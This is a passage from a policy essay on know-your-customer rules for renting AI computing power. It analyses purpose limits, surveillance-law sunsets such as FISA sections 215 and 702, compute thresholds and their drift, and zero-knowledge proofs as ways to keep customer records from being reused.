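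Legislators can also change the figures. The casualty threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier California Assembly analysis of the same bill, so legislators halved it before the bill became law. A KYC clause that referred to California's definition would widen whenever California widened it, without a vote on customer records. A safer clause would state its own definition, count only deaths and serious injuries, and cover attacks whether or not people directed the model.

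### What happened to earlier limits

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 stated its purpose as requiring reports and records with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". This was mostly a statement of aims, though parts of the act also required the Treasury to find that certain records would be useful before it could make banks keep them. The stated purpose was extremely broad from the start, but it did not mention intelligence work.

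The Patriot Act, which President Bush signed on 26 October 2001, added intelligence and counterintelligence work "to protect against international terrorism" to the purpose clause and let intelligence agencies receive the reports. The Senate passed it 98 to 1, six weeks after the September attacks. In January 2021 Congress rewrote the clause again and left out the word "international". The clause failed as a limit because Congress amended it. The government did have to go to Congress to add a new purpose, but that was hardly an obstacle in the autumn of 2001.

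The 2000 regulation that created Eurodac, the European Union's asylum fingerprint database, allowed its data to be used only to work out which country should handle an asylum claim. The European Commission proposed police access in 2009, dropped the idea in 2010 and revived it in 2012. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that having already collected the data was not a reason to use it for something else. The Parliament and the Council approved police access in 2013, and police have been able to search the database since July 2015.

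They can do so only for terrorism and other serious crimes, in specific cases, and after searching several other databases first. These are worthwhile safeguards, and nobody broke the original rule. But the asylum seekers whose fingerprints were already in the database had given them under a narrower law. A further regulation, which took effect in June 2026, added the control of irregular migration to Eurodac's purposes and expanded the database to include facial images and data on children from the age of six. Eurodac's restriction, like the Bank Secrecy Act's, failed because the legislature amended it, which a restriction on officials can't prevent.

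American tax records have stronger protection. *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains that the executive branch used to control access to them. In 1976, after the Watergate scandal and White House efforts to harass people on its "enemies list", Congress made the records confidential under section 6103 of the tax code. Disclosure is lawful only under a listed exception. An official who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to five years, and a taxpayer can sue for at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure.

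In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), relying on an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), that exception requires a written request with the taxpayer's name and address. The information may go only to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, and they may use it only for that investigation.

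ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289. For 42,695 of these, the IRS matched a name and a tax number but did not compare the address ICE had given. ICE's address field needed only a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a postcode, and some entries said "Unknown Address". The government told a judge that a single ICE employee had received about 47,000 responses, and it is hard to see how one person could have been personally investigating everyone on the list.

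Two groups of plaintiffs got different results in the same appeals court. In February 2026, three judges refused to block the agreement (Edwards, 2026). They held that, under the exception's plain words, an address is part of a taxpayer's identity, which the IRS may disclose on a proper request. They rejected the plaintiffs' argument that Congress never meant the exception to be used to supply addresses alone, on a mass scale. They also gave little weight to the IRS's earlier readings of the law.

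The other case concerned what the IRS actually did. A district judge halted the sharing in November 2025, and Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) reports that she later found the agency had broken the law that many times. On appeal, the government argued there was no policy for the court to review. Judge Millett replied that an IRS official's sworn account of the matching was "exhibit A", according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*. The appeals court kept the block in place on 8 September 2026, concluding that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

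The limit on sharing tax data therefore became weaker, even though Congress had not changed the exception to allow more sharing. The exception was interpreted to cover bulk requests for addresses, and the IRS answered requests that didn't meet the remaining conditions. The limit still had some effect, because the courts stopped further transfers and a Massachusetts judge barred ICE from using the data it already had. The government has appealed against that order too.

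Private lawsuits achieved this. The criminal penalties did not prevent the disclosures, and there seem to have been no prosecutions. At $1,000 each, 42,695 unlawful disclosures could cost the government about $43 million if every taxpayer sued and won, but the code excuses disclosures that result from a good-faith misreading of section 6103. The appeals court warned in closing that the IRS was "on notice twice over", so officials who repeated the practice would struggle to claim an honest mistake.

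### Government access under the Fourth Amendment

If a KYC law contains no use restriction, an American customer's remaining protection against a government search is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search a home, but they often don't need one for records that a company holds.

The main precedent is *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents investigating an unlicensed whiskey distillery used subpoenas to get a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records, because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and accepted the risk that they would tell the government. The Court thought it made no difference that the banks kept such records partly because the Bank Secrecy Act required it. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.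 It probably covers a compute KYC file, since the customer gives a name and address to the provider much as a depositor does to a bank.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to a week of records showing which masts a suspect's mobile phone had used. Such records reveal where a person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, and nobody who carries a phone can avoid creating them.

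*Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, went further. Police with no suspect in a robbery at a Virginia credit union obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres. Google eventually named three users, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held that even two hours of location data was private enough that collecting it counted as a search, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the vote as 6–3 and quote Justice Alito's warning in dissent that the ruling would "send seismic waves" through the law.

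The ruling does little to protect a customer's name, because the majority repeated the statement in *Carpenter* that location data is "qualitatively different" from bank records. It may do more to protect what customers store. The Supreme Court compared location data to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers. A developer could make the same argument about its training data, but the opinion is about people's ordinary use of phones, and a court might not extend it to a company renting ten thousand chips.

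Lu's study of compute monitoring, which appeared before *Chatrie*, centers on that distinction between records about a customer and the customer's own material. Lu argues that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect the amount of compute a customer bought or the provider's usage logs, because providers keep these records for ordinary business. Courts have treated internet addresses the same way. Encrypted training data is different because the customer has deliberately kept the provider from reading it. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase, but notes that the legal scholar Orin Kerr thinks it is more like writing in a foreign language.

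The Amendment can also apply to a search by a provider acting for the government. Courts have let technology companies scan for images of child abuse without a warrant because the companies had their own business reasons for scanning. A law that forced cloud companies to inspect customers' training data would be harder to defend, since the large providers have designed their services to avoid seeing it. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would not have turned providers into government agents, because it required them to report training runs they knew about but not to search for others.

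If software flags a training run as suspicious and no employee looks at the data, officials who open it may see more than the provider did. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant for that, and about whether customers consent to a search by accepting a company's terms of service.

*Chatrie* also shows how demand for a company's data can grow. Google received its first warrant of this kind in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020, although no new statute encouraged police to seek them. Under *Miller*, investigators would not need a warrant to get KYC files, so a use restriction in the KYC law would protect those files more than the Constitution would.

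### The case against narrow clauses

A strict clause will sometimes protect someone who deserves no protection. Suppose a man uses a rented server to extort money from a small hospital, and three patients die. The provider has checked his passport, but under the model clause it would have to withhold his name from the police because three deaths would not count as a catastrophe. The victims' families and most voters would find that hard to accept.

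The Trump administration made a general version of this argument about tax records, claiming that sharing information across agencies is "essential" for identifying who is in the country, including violent criminals (quoted in the Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*). When the government complained that the court order would hinder investigations, the appeals court answered, as FedScoop reports, "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court". That answer settles who should set the limits on sharing, but not whether Congress set the right ones.

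The best-known example comes from the weeks before the September 2001 attacks. An FBI agent working on a criminal case wanted to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack one of the planes. Colleagues told him he couldn't, because of rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that they had misunderstood the rules, which would have let him take part. Although supporters of narrow clauses can say that the limit itself was not at fault, officials who fear punishment tend to read a limit more strictly than intended, and the penalties in the model clause include prison.

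Lu recommends limiting the information that governments can request, but acknowledges that the scheme may be less useful if regulators receive less. If the purpose clause leaves existing billing records alone, police investigating the hospital case could still subpoena the account name, payment details and log-in addresses, as they can now. They would lose only the extra accuracy of the passport check. With a high compute threshold, they would lose almost nothing, because the extortionist's server would never have needed a check.

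If that is still too strict, lawmakers could add an exception for serious crimes, with a judge's approval, but they would need to choose the crimes carefully. Eurodac's exception uses the 32 categories of offence in the law on European arrest warrants, provided the maximum sentence is at least three years. Those categories include murder and the sexual exploitation of children, but also computer-related crime, "counterfeiting and piracy of products" and sabotage. A compute KYC law with the same list could therefore give customer data to the cybercrime unit, the film studio and, if protesters had damaged a pipeline, the official investigating them. An exception limited to murder, kidnapping and child abuse would cover the hardest cases without giving the studio access.

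## Sunsets

A use restriction lasts only until a legislature amends it. A sunset is a date on which a legal power ends unless lawmakers renew it, so they have to vote again to keep the power even if nobody has proposed a change. How much a sunset protects customers depends on who has to renew the power and what happens to the customer files if it expires.

### Who has to win the vote

Suppose Congress passes a permanent law requiring checks on large cloud customers, and officials later use the customer files against protesters. To repeal the law, opponents need a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 Senate votes, and the signature of a president whose officials are using the files. If the president vetoes the repeal, they need a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

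A law with a five-year sunset expires unless the House and Senate pass a renewal and the president signs it, so opponents can end the law by blocking renewal at any one of those points. The opponents' advantage shrinks when legislators expect voters to blame them for an attack that follows a lapse. It also shrinks when the people voting on renewal are close to the body under review, as with FATF's fixed-term mandates, which ministers renewed every time.

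### What expires

An expiry date can apply to the rule that makes providers check customers, to the government's power to demand the files, or to the files themselves. If only the rule expires, providers stop asking new customers for passports, but officials can still demand old customers' records. If the power to demand files also expires, officials can still search the files they have already copied, so the home addresses of everyone the scheme covered could remain in a government database after the scheme legally ends.

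Officials tend to defend that kind of search. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) quotes Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), who told Congress it would be a mistake to require a separate warrant for "information we already collected for intelligence purposes". Officials could still make that argument after collection stops, unless a law orders the data deleted.

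### Section 215 of the Patriot Act

Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court to order a business to hand over records for investigations of terrorism and espionage. It dealt with records that companies hold about their customers, so it is a closer parallel to compute KYC than wiretapping is. Congress extended Section 215 nine times.

| Date of law | New expiry date | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|
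| October 2001 | 31 December 2005 | Created |
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | None |
| February 2006 | 10 March 2006 | None |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | Slightly narrower: FBI must show grounds for relevance |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | None |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | None |
| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 | None |
| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | None |
| June 2015 | 15 December 2019 | Narrower: no bulk collection |
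| November 2019 | 15 March 2020 | None; then lapsed |

In 2006 the court secretly accepted that section 215 allowed the NSA to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. This was the largest widening, but it is not in the table because Congress never voted on it. The sunset required Congress to keep voting on the section itself, and Congress extended it four times while the public, and apparently many legislators, did not know about the collection.

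Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised it, and at the start of June the section expired for a day. The USA Freedom Act then restored the section in a narrower form. The telephone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific search term. The deadline helped the reformers in this case, because their opponents could not keep the old law by waiting.

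In 2020 the House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders abandoned the effort. Congress has not revived section 215. But a saving clause let the FBI keep using it in investigations that had begun before the lapse, and the lapse did not require agencies to delete records. The FBI also still had subpoenas and a narrower records power from before 2001, so legislators could let section 215 expire while giving up fairly little.

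### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each person. The program had nearly 350,000 targets a year by 2026. The agencies also collect messages Americans send to those targets, and the FBI can search for those messages. WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* mentions improper FBI searches connected with the Capitol riot and the racial justice protests of 2020.

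| Date of law | New expiry date | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | 31 December 2012 | Created |
| December 2012 | 31 December 2017 | None |
| December 2017 | 19 January 2018 | None |
| January 2018 | 31 December 2023 | Mixed: a court order for some FBI searches, but a way to restart a type of collection the NSA had dropped |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | None |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Mostly wider: more companies and purposes, but limits on FBI searches |
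| 17 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | None |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | None; then lapsed |

The 2024 renewal is the clearest case of a sunset helping a power to grow. It added drug trafficking to the kinds of foreign intelligence that agencies could seek, and allowed searches to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States. It also extended the duty to cooperate to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. According to press reports, officials wanted this wording to cover data centres. Senator Mark Warner promised to narrow it later, but no such change became law that year. A House amendment that would have required warrants for searches about Americans failed in a 212–212 tie.

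Anyone who objected to the new wording in April 2024 had to accept it or risk ending the whole programme within hours. Without the deadline, officials would have needed time and votes for a separate bill on data centres.

In 2026 the deadline let members of Congress block the programme's renewal. Republican defections defeated five-year and eighteen-month extensions, and Congress passed two short ones instead. In June, Democrats refused to support another while Bill Pulte, a Trump loyalist with no known background in national security, was acting intelligence director. The House rejected a temporary extension by 218 votes to 198, and section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June. Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), an opinion piece by a critic of the programme, notes that the sunset covered all of FISA's Title VII, including powers to target Americans abroad.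 FISA's older powers, which need a court's approval for each target, have no expiry date.

Collection continued after the statute lapsed because a court authorises it for a year at a time, and the law lets each authorisation remain in force for its full term. According to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), companies must still comply and face fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse. The current orders last until 17 March 2027, so surveillance can continue for months after the first sunset to end the statute.

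Congress had still not renewed the law by 20 November. That day, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats, wanted to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan to put the extension in the annual defence bill. Members who want to stop the extension would then have to vote against the whole bill. Senator Ron Wyden opposes any renewal without major reforms, and told Sledge he had never felt so close to getting them.

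### Renewal by signature

The orders on foreign cloud customers rest on the national emergency over cyber attacks that President Obama declared in April 2015. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Obama, Trump and Biden all signed these notices, and by the spring of 2025 the emergency had been renewed ten times.

This is formally the strictest sunset in this field because the power can lapse every year, but the president, whose own powers are at stake, can prevent that by signing a short document. Opponents can end the emergency only if both chambers pass a resolution, which the president can veto. Congress passed two such resolutions in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed both, and Congress did not override either veto.

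Presidents have also used emergency declarations to keep regulations in force after the law behind them expired. The statute behind American export controls lapsed in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared an emergency over the lapse, and presidents renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018.

### How often sunsets end anything

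Most of the research on sunset laws is about American state agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. When the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the states in 1990, roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time and seldom ended a sizable agency, though they often changed how agencies worked.

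Texas kept its sunset system, which reviews about 130 agencies, usually every twelve years. The state's sunset commission counts about 40 agencies abolished outright since 1977, and about 50 more merged or transferred. Fewer than one review in ten has led to outright abolition. The comparison with surveillance is loose, because an intelligence programme has many more defenders than a board that licenses a small trade. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for identity checks or surveillance powers.

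The Texas figure makes 90 per cent a reasonable chance of renewal to assume for illustration. If a power faces five independent renewals, each with that chance, it survives all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A sunset would therefore end about two in five such powers.

But renewals aren't independent. Suppose half of all such powers are certain to be renewed, and the rest have an 80 per cent chance each time. The average chance at the first renewal is still 90 per cent, but the share that survives all five rises to (1 + 0.8⁵)/2, or about 66 per cent. A power that has survived four renewals has a 94 per cent chance at the fifth, because most of the powers that could lapse already have.

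A power can also become harder to end as it ages, because agencies come to rely on the files and companies have already paid for the software. A scandal, such as the one Snowden's leak caused, makes a power easier to end. Some renewals are hardly separate tests of whether a power will last. The two short extensions of section 215 in the winter of 2005–06 were stages of one negotiation, so counting them as two successful renewals would make the power look less likely to lapse than it was.

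### Better designs

A compute KYC law could require providers and agencies to automatically destroy stored customer records within 90 days of the law's expiry, except for those that a judge orders them to keep for a named investigation or lawsuit. Reviving the scheme would then mean collecting everything again, as it would for the federal register of company owners. But deletion makes a lapse more frightening, so undecided legislators may renew the law to avoid losing the records. Sealing the records during the 90 days would let Congress finish debating renewal while preventing officials from using them.

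A mandatory independent review would give legislators the information they lacked during the early renewals of section 215. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. For compute KYC, a reviewer would report who had asked for files, for what purpose, and how many requests concerned a catastrophic risk. The reviewer would need access to secret legal interpretations as well as figures. A president can disable a watchdog by removing its members, and Trump removed three of the Board's members in January 2025. The law should therefore make the power expire if the report does not appear.

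Separate votes on each purpose would stop an unpopular purpose from passing because it was bundled with a popular one. If 70 senators wanted checks against biological weapons and only 30 wanted them for copyright enforcement, a single bill containing both might well pass, because the 70 would not want to lose the biological checks. In a separate vote, copyright enforcement would fail. A ban on adding purposes at renewal would have a similar effect. In 2024, it would have forced officials to defend the drug-trafficking provision in its own bill, without the pressure of an expiry date.

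Neither voting rule can bind a later Congress, which could put everything back in a single bill, though supporters of a new purpose would at least have to set the rule aside openly. Automatic deletion is sturdier because it takes effect if Congress does nothing, and I expect it to limit reuse more than the other designs would.

### What a deadline costs

A cloud provider has less reason to build a good system if the duty to check customers may soon end. A $12 million system costs $1 million a year if it is used for twelve years, but $4 million a year if it is used for three. A provider expecting the shorter life may instead hire a few clerks to look at passports, who will probably miss more false identities. But a provider that has spent little also has less reason to want the scheme kept, so keeping the scheme easy to end means accepting some waste.

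Uncertainty about renewal can also disrupt a scheme that already works. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports that in April 2026 some telecommunications carriers indicated they might stop taking part in section 702 if it expired, because they feared legal liability. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants stronger privacy rules, told KIOS that the surveillance court would quickly settle any resulting legal challenge. Glenn Gerstell, another former NSA general counsel, also did not consider the lapse a horrific risk, but he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove.

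Deadlines also give a few members the power to demand unrelated favours. Grayer (2026) describes in *FISA* how conservative Republicans withheld their votes in April until the House speaker attached a ban on a government digital currency that did not exist. The Senate would not accept the ban, and the House bill's reforms, including prison terms of up to five years for intentional misuse, failed with it. The dispute over Pulte in June also had little to do with the text of section 702, though it is fair to consider who runs a surveillance programme before renewing it.

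A longer term, perhaps five to seven years, would reduce both drawbacks. Setting the date well away from elections and the end of a budget year might also help, although legislators can postpone almost any deadline to one of those times.

### No end date for the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips appears to have no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists only two dates at the head of the rule, the day it took effect and the deadline for comments, and the summaries by WilmerHale and Holland & Knight mention no sunset. Because it is an "interim final rule", the bureau may revise the text after reading the comments, but the rule stays in force if it never does. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, and the duty continues after that deadline.

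The bureau could add an end date itself, but it could also move that date. In November 2025 it suspended a different rule, on companies owned by those on its restricted lists. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension". A later notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), moved the date to 10 January 2027, and the bureau did not have to ask for public comment first. This extension kept a restriction suspended, but the bureau could use the same procedure to keep one in force.

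Only Congress could impose a sunset that the bureau could not postpone. But the chip bills under discussion lean towards permanent controls. Lau and colleagues report that the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which sponsors hope to attach to the defence bill, would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

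## Thresholds and limits on the data collected

A use restriction or a sunset clause protects customers only while officials obey it and legislators leave it alone. A high threshold protects customers who fall below it because officials can't reuse records that were never collected. If a scheme covers only customers with enormous amounts of computing power, it has no records on pirate sites, fraud gangs or protest groups. Officials who wanted to use the scheme against those groups would first have to lower the threshold, which outsiders can notice more easily than a new use for old records.

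### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The November 2026 rule measures computing power in TPP, a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same either way. National Law Review (2026) gives the figure as 15,832, so the threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s. A server with eight H100s reaches about 1 per cent of the threshold.

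TPP measures speed, whereas Heim and Egan's threshold of 10²⁶ counts the total operations in a training run. If the 758 chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak on 16-bit numbers, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days. At that rate they would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, or about half as long if they used 8-bit numbers throughout.

The 758 chips could still train a useful model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which the chips could perform in about five months. The November threshold is therefore high for a hacker or a blogger, but low for a company that trains language models.

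### How much computing the other purposes need

Nobody seems to have published measurements of the computing power behind real cyber attacks, influence campaigns or pirate sites, but the gap is so wide that a rough estimate is enough. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download and run on a single H100. It performs roughly 10¹⁰ operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A million posts of 100 tokens each would take about 10¹⁸ operations, one hundred-millionth of 10²⁶. An H100 running at 5 per cent of its peak speed would finish them in under six hours, for about $30 at the hourly price Heim and Egan assumed. If the model writes out reasoning before each post, the cost could be several times higher, but one chip would still be enough.

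An AI agent that looks for flaws in software reads and writes much more, but one chip running the same model could process a billion tokens in less than three days. Some attackers don't rent chips. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations. A cloud provider's customer records would have listed Anthropic rather than the attackers.

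The table compares these activities with the November threshold. The chip numbers are estimates, and the figures for training runs are based on an assumed 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Activity | Chips needed | Share of 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days | About 48,000 H100s | 63 times |
| Training run of DeepSeek-R1's size in 90 days | About 1,300 H100s | 1.7 times |
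| Searching software for flaws with an AI agent | One server with eight H100s | 1 per cent |
| Writing a million short posts in a day | One H100 | 0.1 per cent |
| Streaming pirated films | No AI chips | None |

High thresholds help keep the checks from widening because they exclude systems that need less computing power, and some critics dislike them for that reason. Matsakis (2023), in *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*, quoted the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor as saying that harmful tools such as facial recognition take far less computing power and would probably escape the checks. He called the plan "very shortsighted" from the perspective of harm. He was right about what it would miss, but a threshold low enough to catch those tools would also bring in many ordinary customers.

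Fear of catastrophe can also lead people to propose a very low threshold. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. Their plan would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and come to about 2 per cent of the November threshold. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting a limit too high is worse than setting it too low. Their plan relies more on inspecting chips than on identifying customers, but a KYC law with the same limits would cover university laboratories and small start-ups from its first day, even if its purpose never widened.

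### Why a fixed threshold drifts

With each generation, fewer chips are needed to exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP. National Law Review estimates that it takes 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or 223 of the newer B300s. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) rates the B300 slightly higher, at 3.54 times the H200, which would reduce the number to 215. The paper covers 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025, and finds that performance on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. If TPP kept growing at that rate, it would take only about 20 chips released in 2030 to exceed the threshold.

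Those 20 chips would do no more arithmetic than 758 H100s, but they would cost less. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41 per cent a year. At Scher and colleagues' price, 758 H100s cost about $24 million in 2025. If the trend continued, the same computing power would cost about $4.3 million in 2030 and less than $800,000 in 2035. A rule written for companies that can spend tens of millions on chips would by then cover many medium-sized firms, though this would happen later if progress slowed.

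Thresholds also move because companies design products to stay under them. The 2022 export controls covered chips that had at least 4,800 TPP and could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to its banned chips but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security banned those too, and by January 2025 its criteria covered some chips with as little as 1,600 TPP. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the 2023 revision as evidence that technical thresholds are workable, since it appears to have covered the relevant chips and left smuggling as the main way around the controls. The revision may well have been necessary, but if officials lower a customer threshold in response to evasion, the checks will also cover smaller customers who were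 not evading anything.

### The $10,000 cash report

American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1972. The 1972 threshold was worth over $70,000 in today's money, but the government never indexed it to inflation. The requirement therefore now covers much smaller transactions, although no legislator ever voted to lower the threshold.

Raising the threshold has been slow. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that at a September 2026 hearing, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee complained that a Treasury report on updating the thresholds was five years overdue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the department was considering higher thresholds and might also give banks credit for how long they had known a customer.

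A threshold for computing power would become outdated much faster than one set in dollars. Inflation took about half a century to reduce the real value of $10,000 to a seventh. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by 41 per cent a year, the cost of a fixed amount of computing power falls to a seventh in less than six years.

Officials sometimes lower a threshold deliberately. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and currency exchanges, to report cash transactions above $200 in parts of Texas and California near the Mexican border. It later raised the threshold to $1,000. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes the order that took effect on 3 September 2026, which covers parts of five counties in Texas and three in New Mexico. One of the New Mexico counties, San Juan, borders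 Colorado, at the opposite end of the state from Mexico.

The orders' stated aim is to trace the money of Mexican drug cartels, which is close to the original purpose of banks' customer checks. FinCEN therefore collected data on many more customers without adding a new purpose. Each order can last at most 180 days, but FinCEN has been issuing and renewing them since early 2025.

In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed a larger cut, which would have lowered the threshold for keeping records of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. The plan would also have applied to cryptocurrency (Keely, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, 2026). The agencies withdrew it in November 2026, so the threshold stays at $3,000 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026). Because the cut was proposed openly, opponents had six years to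 object. Inflation lowers a threshold's real value without any proposal to oppose, which is a good reason to deal with drift when drafting a compute KYC law.

### Indexing and what it would miss

A law could raise its threshold each year in line with the computing power that a dollar buys, much as some countries raise tax bands with inflation. The checks would then keep covering customers with roughly the same budgets.

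Heim and Egan recognised that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Matsakis predicted in 2023 that a threshold could be out of date before the Commerce Department settled on it.

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that the requirement halves every year. In three years it would be 1.25 × 10²⁵. If the threshold for a check started at 10²⁶ and rose by 41 per cent a year, it would by then be 2.8 × 10²⁶, and a developer could train the dangerous model with about 1/22 of that amount. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, the model would take one-eighth of it, which would still not trigger a check. Safety is a reason to lower the threshold over time, but sparing smaller customers is a reason to raise it, and no index can do both.

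One compromise is a threshold that rises automatically each year and is hard to lower. The agency could lower it only after publishing evidence that a model below the threshold had a specified dangerous ability, and the cut would lapse after 180 days unless the legislature approved it. FinCEN's border orders show why the agency shouldn't be able to renew the cut alone. The drawback is that a dangerous developer might train a model without a check while the agency gathered its evidence.

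Officials could instead drop the numerical threshold and ask cloud providers to judge which customers are worrying. Matsakis objected that providers would have to spy on customers with whom they often have conflicts of interest. Microsoft, for example, would have had to report on start-ups competing with OpenAI, in which it had invested. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was a partial step toward this approach. Lu notes that it made reporting depend partly on what a model could do without specifying how to determine that, so a provider might have had to look at training data. With a numerical threshold, even an imperfect one, a provider can at least use its billing records to decide whether to report a customer.

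### Who holds the records

The checks will create files on customers above the threshold, and where those files are kept affects how easily officials can reuse them. For example, an official might want the names of all cloud customers with investors from a certain country, for a purpose not mentioned in the law. With a central register, the official could search every file in minutes, and nobody outside the agency would need to know.

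If providers keep the records and release them only under a court order, officials have to justify each request to a judge, and the provider's lawyers can challenge it. This slows investigators down, and they can't easily spot a customer that has split its work among several providers. It also protects customers only if judges refuse requests for whole customer lists, because a handful of those lists would cover most of the large cloud customers.

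The November rule leaves customer files with data centre operators but doesn't require officials to get a court order to see them. Chip sellers also have to keep records of the operator's checks, so an operator that buys from three suppliers could leave information about the same customers in four places. Officials could request it from any of the four, and hackers could attack any of them. Suppliers could reduce this copying by accepting an independent auditor's signed statement of the results, but it is unclear whether the bureau would allow this.

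### Proof without a name

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For customer checks, a bank that already knows a company would verify its owners and issue a signed digital certificate. The company's software would turn the certificate into a proof that a recognised bank had checked the company and found no owner in a listed country. The cloud provider could verify the proof without learning the company's name. The certificate could also produce the same code at every provider, so that providers could add up the company's total use. An official who later searched the records would find only these codes and the chip hours used.

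Google added zero-knowledge age proofs to its Wallet app in 2025, so the technique works in a consumer product. Nobody seems to have deployed such proofs for cloud customers, and ownership is harder to certify than age because it changes and often runs through several companies. Large customers also sign contracts and pay by bank transfer, so a provider that rents out $20 million of computing power will know who is paying for it.

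The method looks more promising for chip sellers' checks on data centre operators. An operator could prove to a seller that its restricted customers use less than 12 million TPP in total, without handing over a customer list. Somebody would still have to check that the operator had entered its data honestly.

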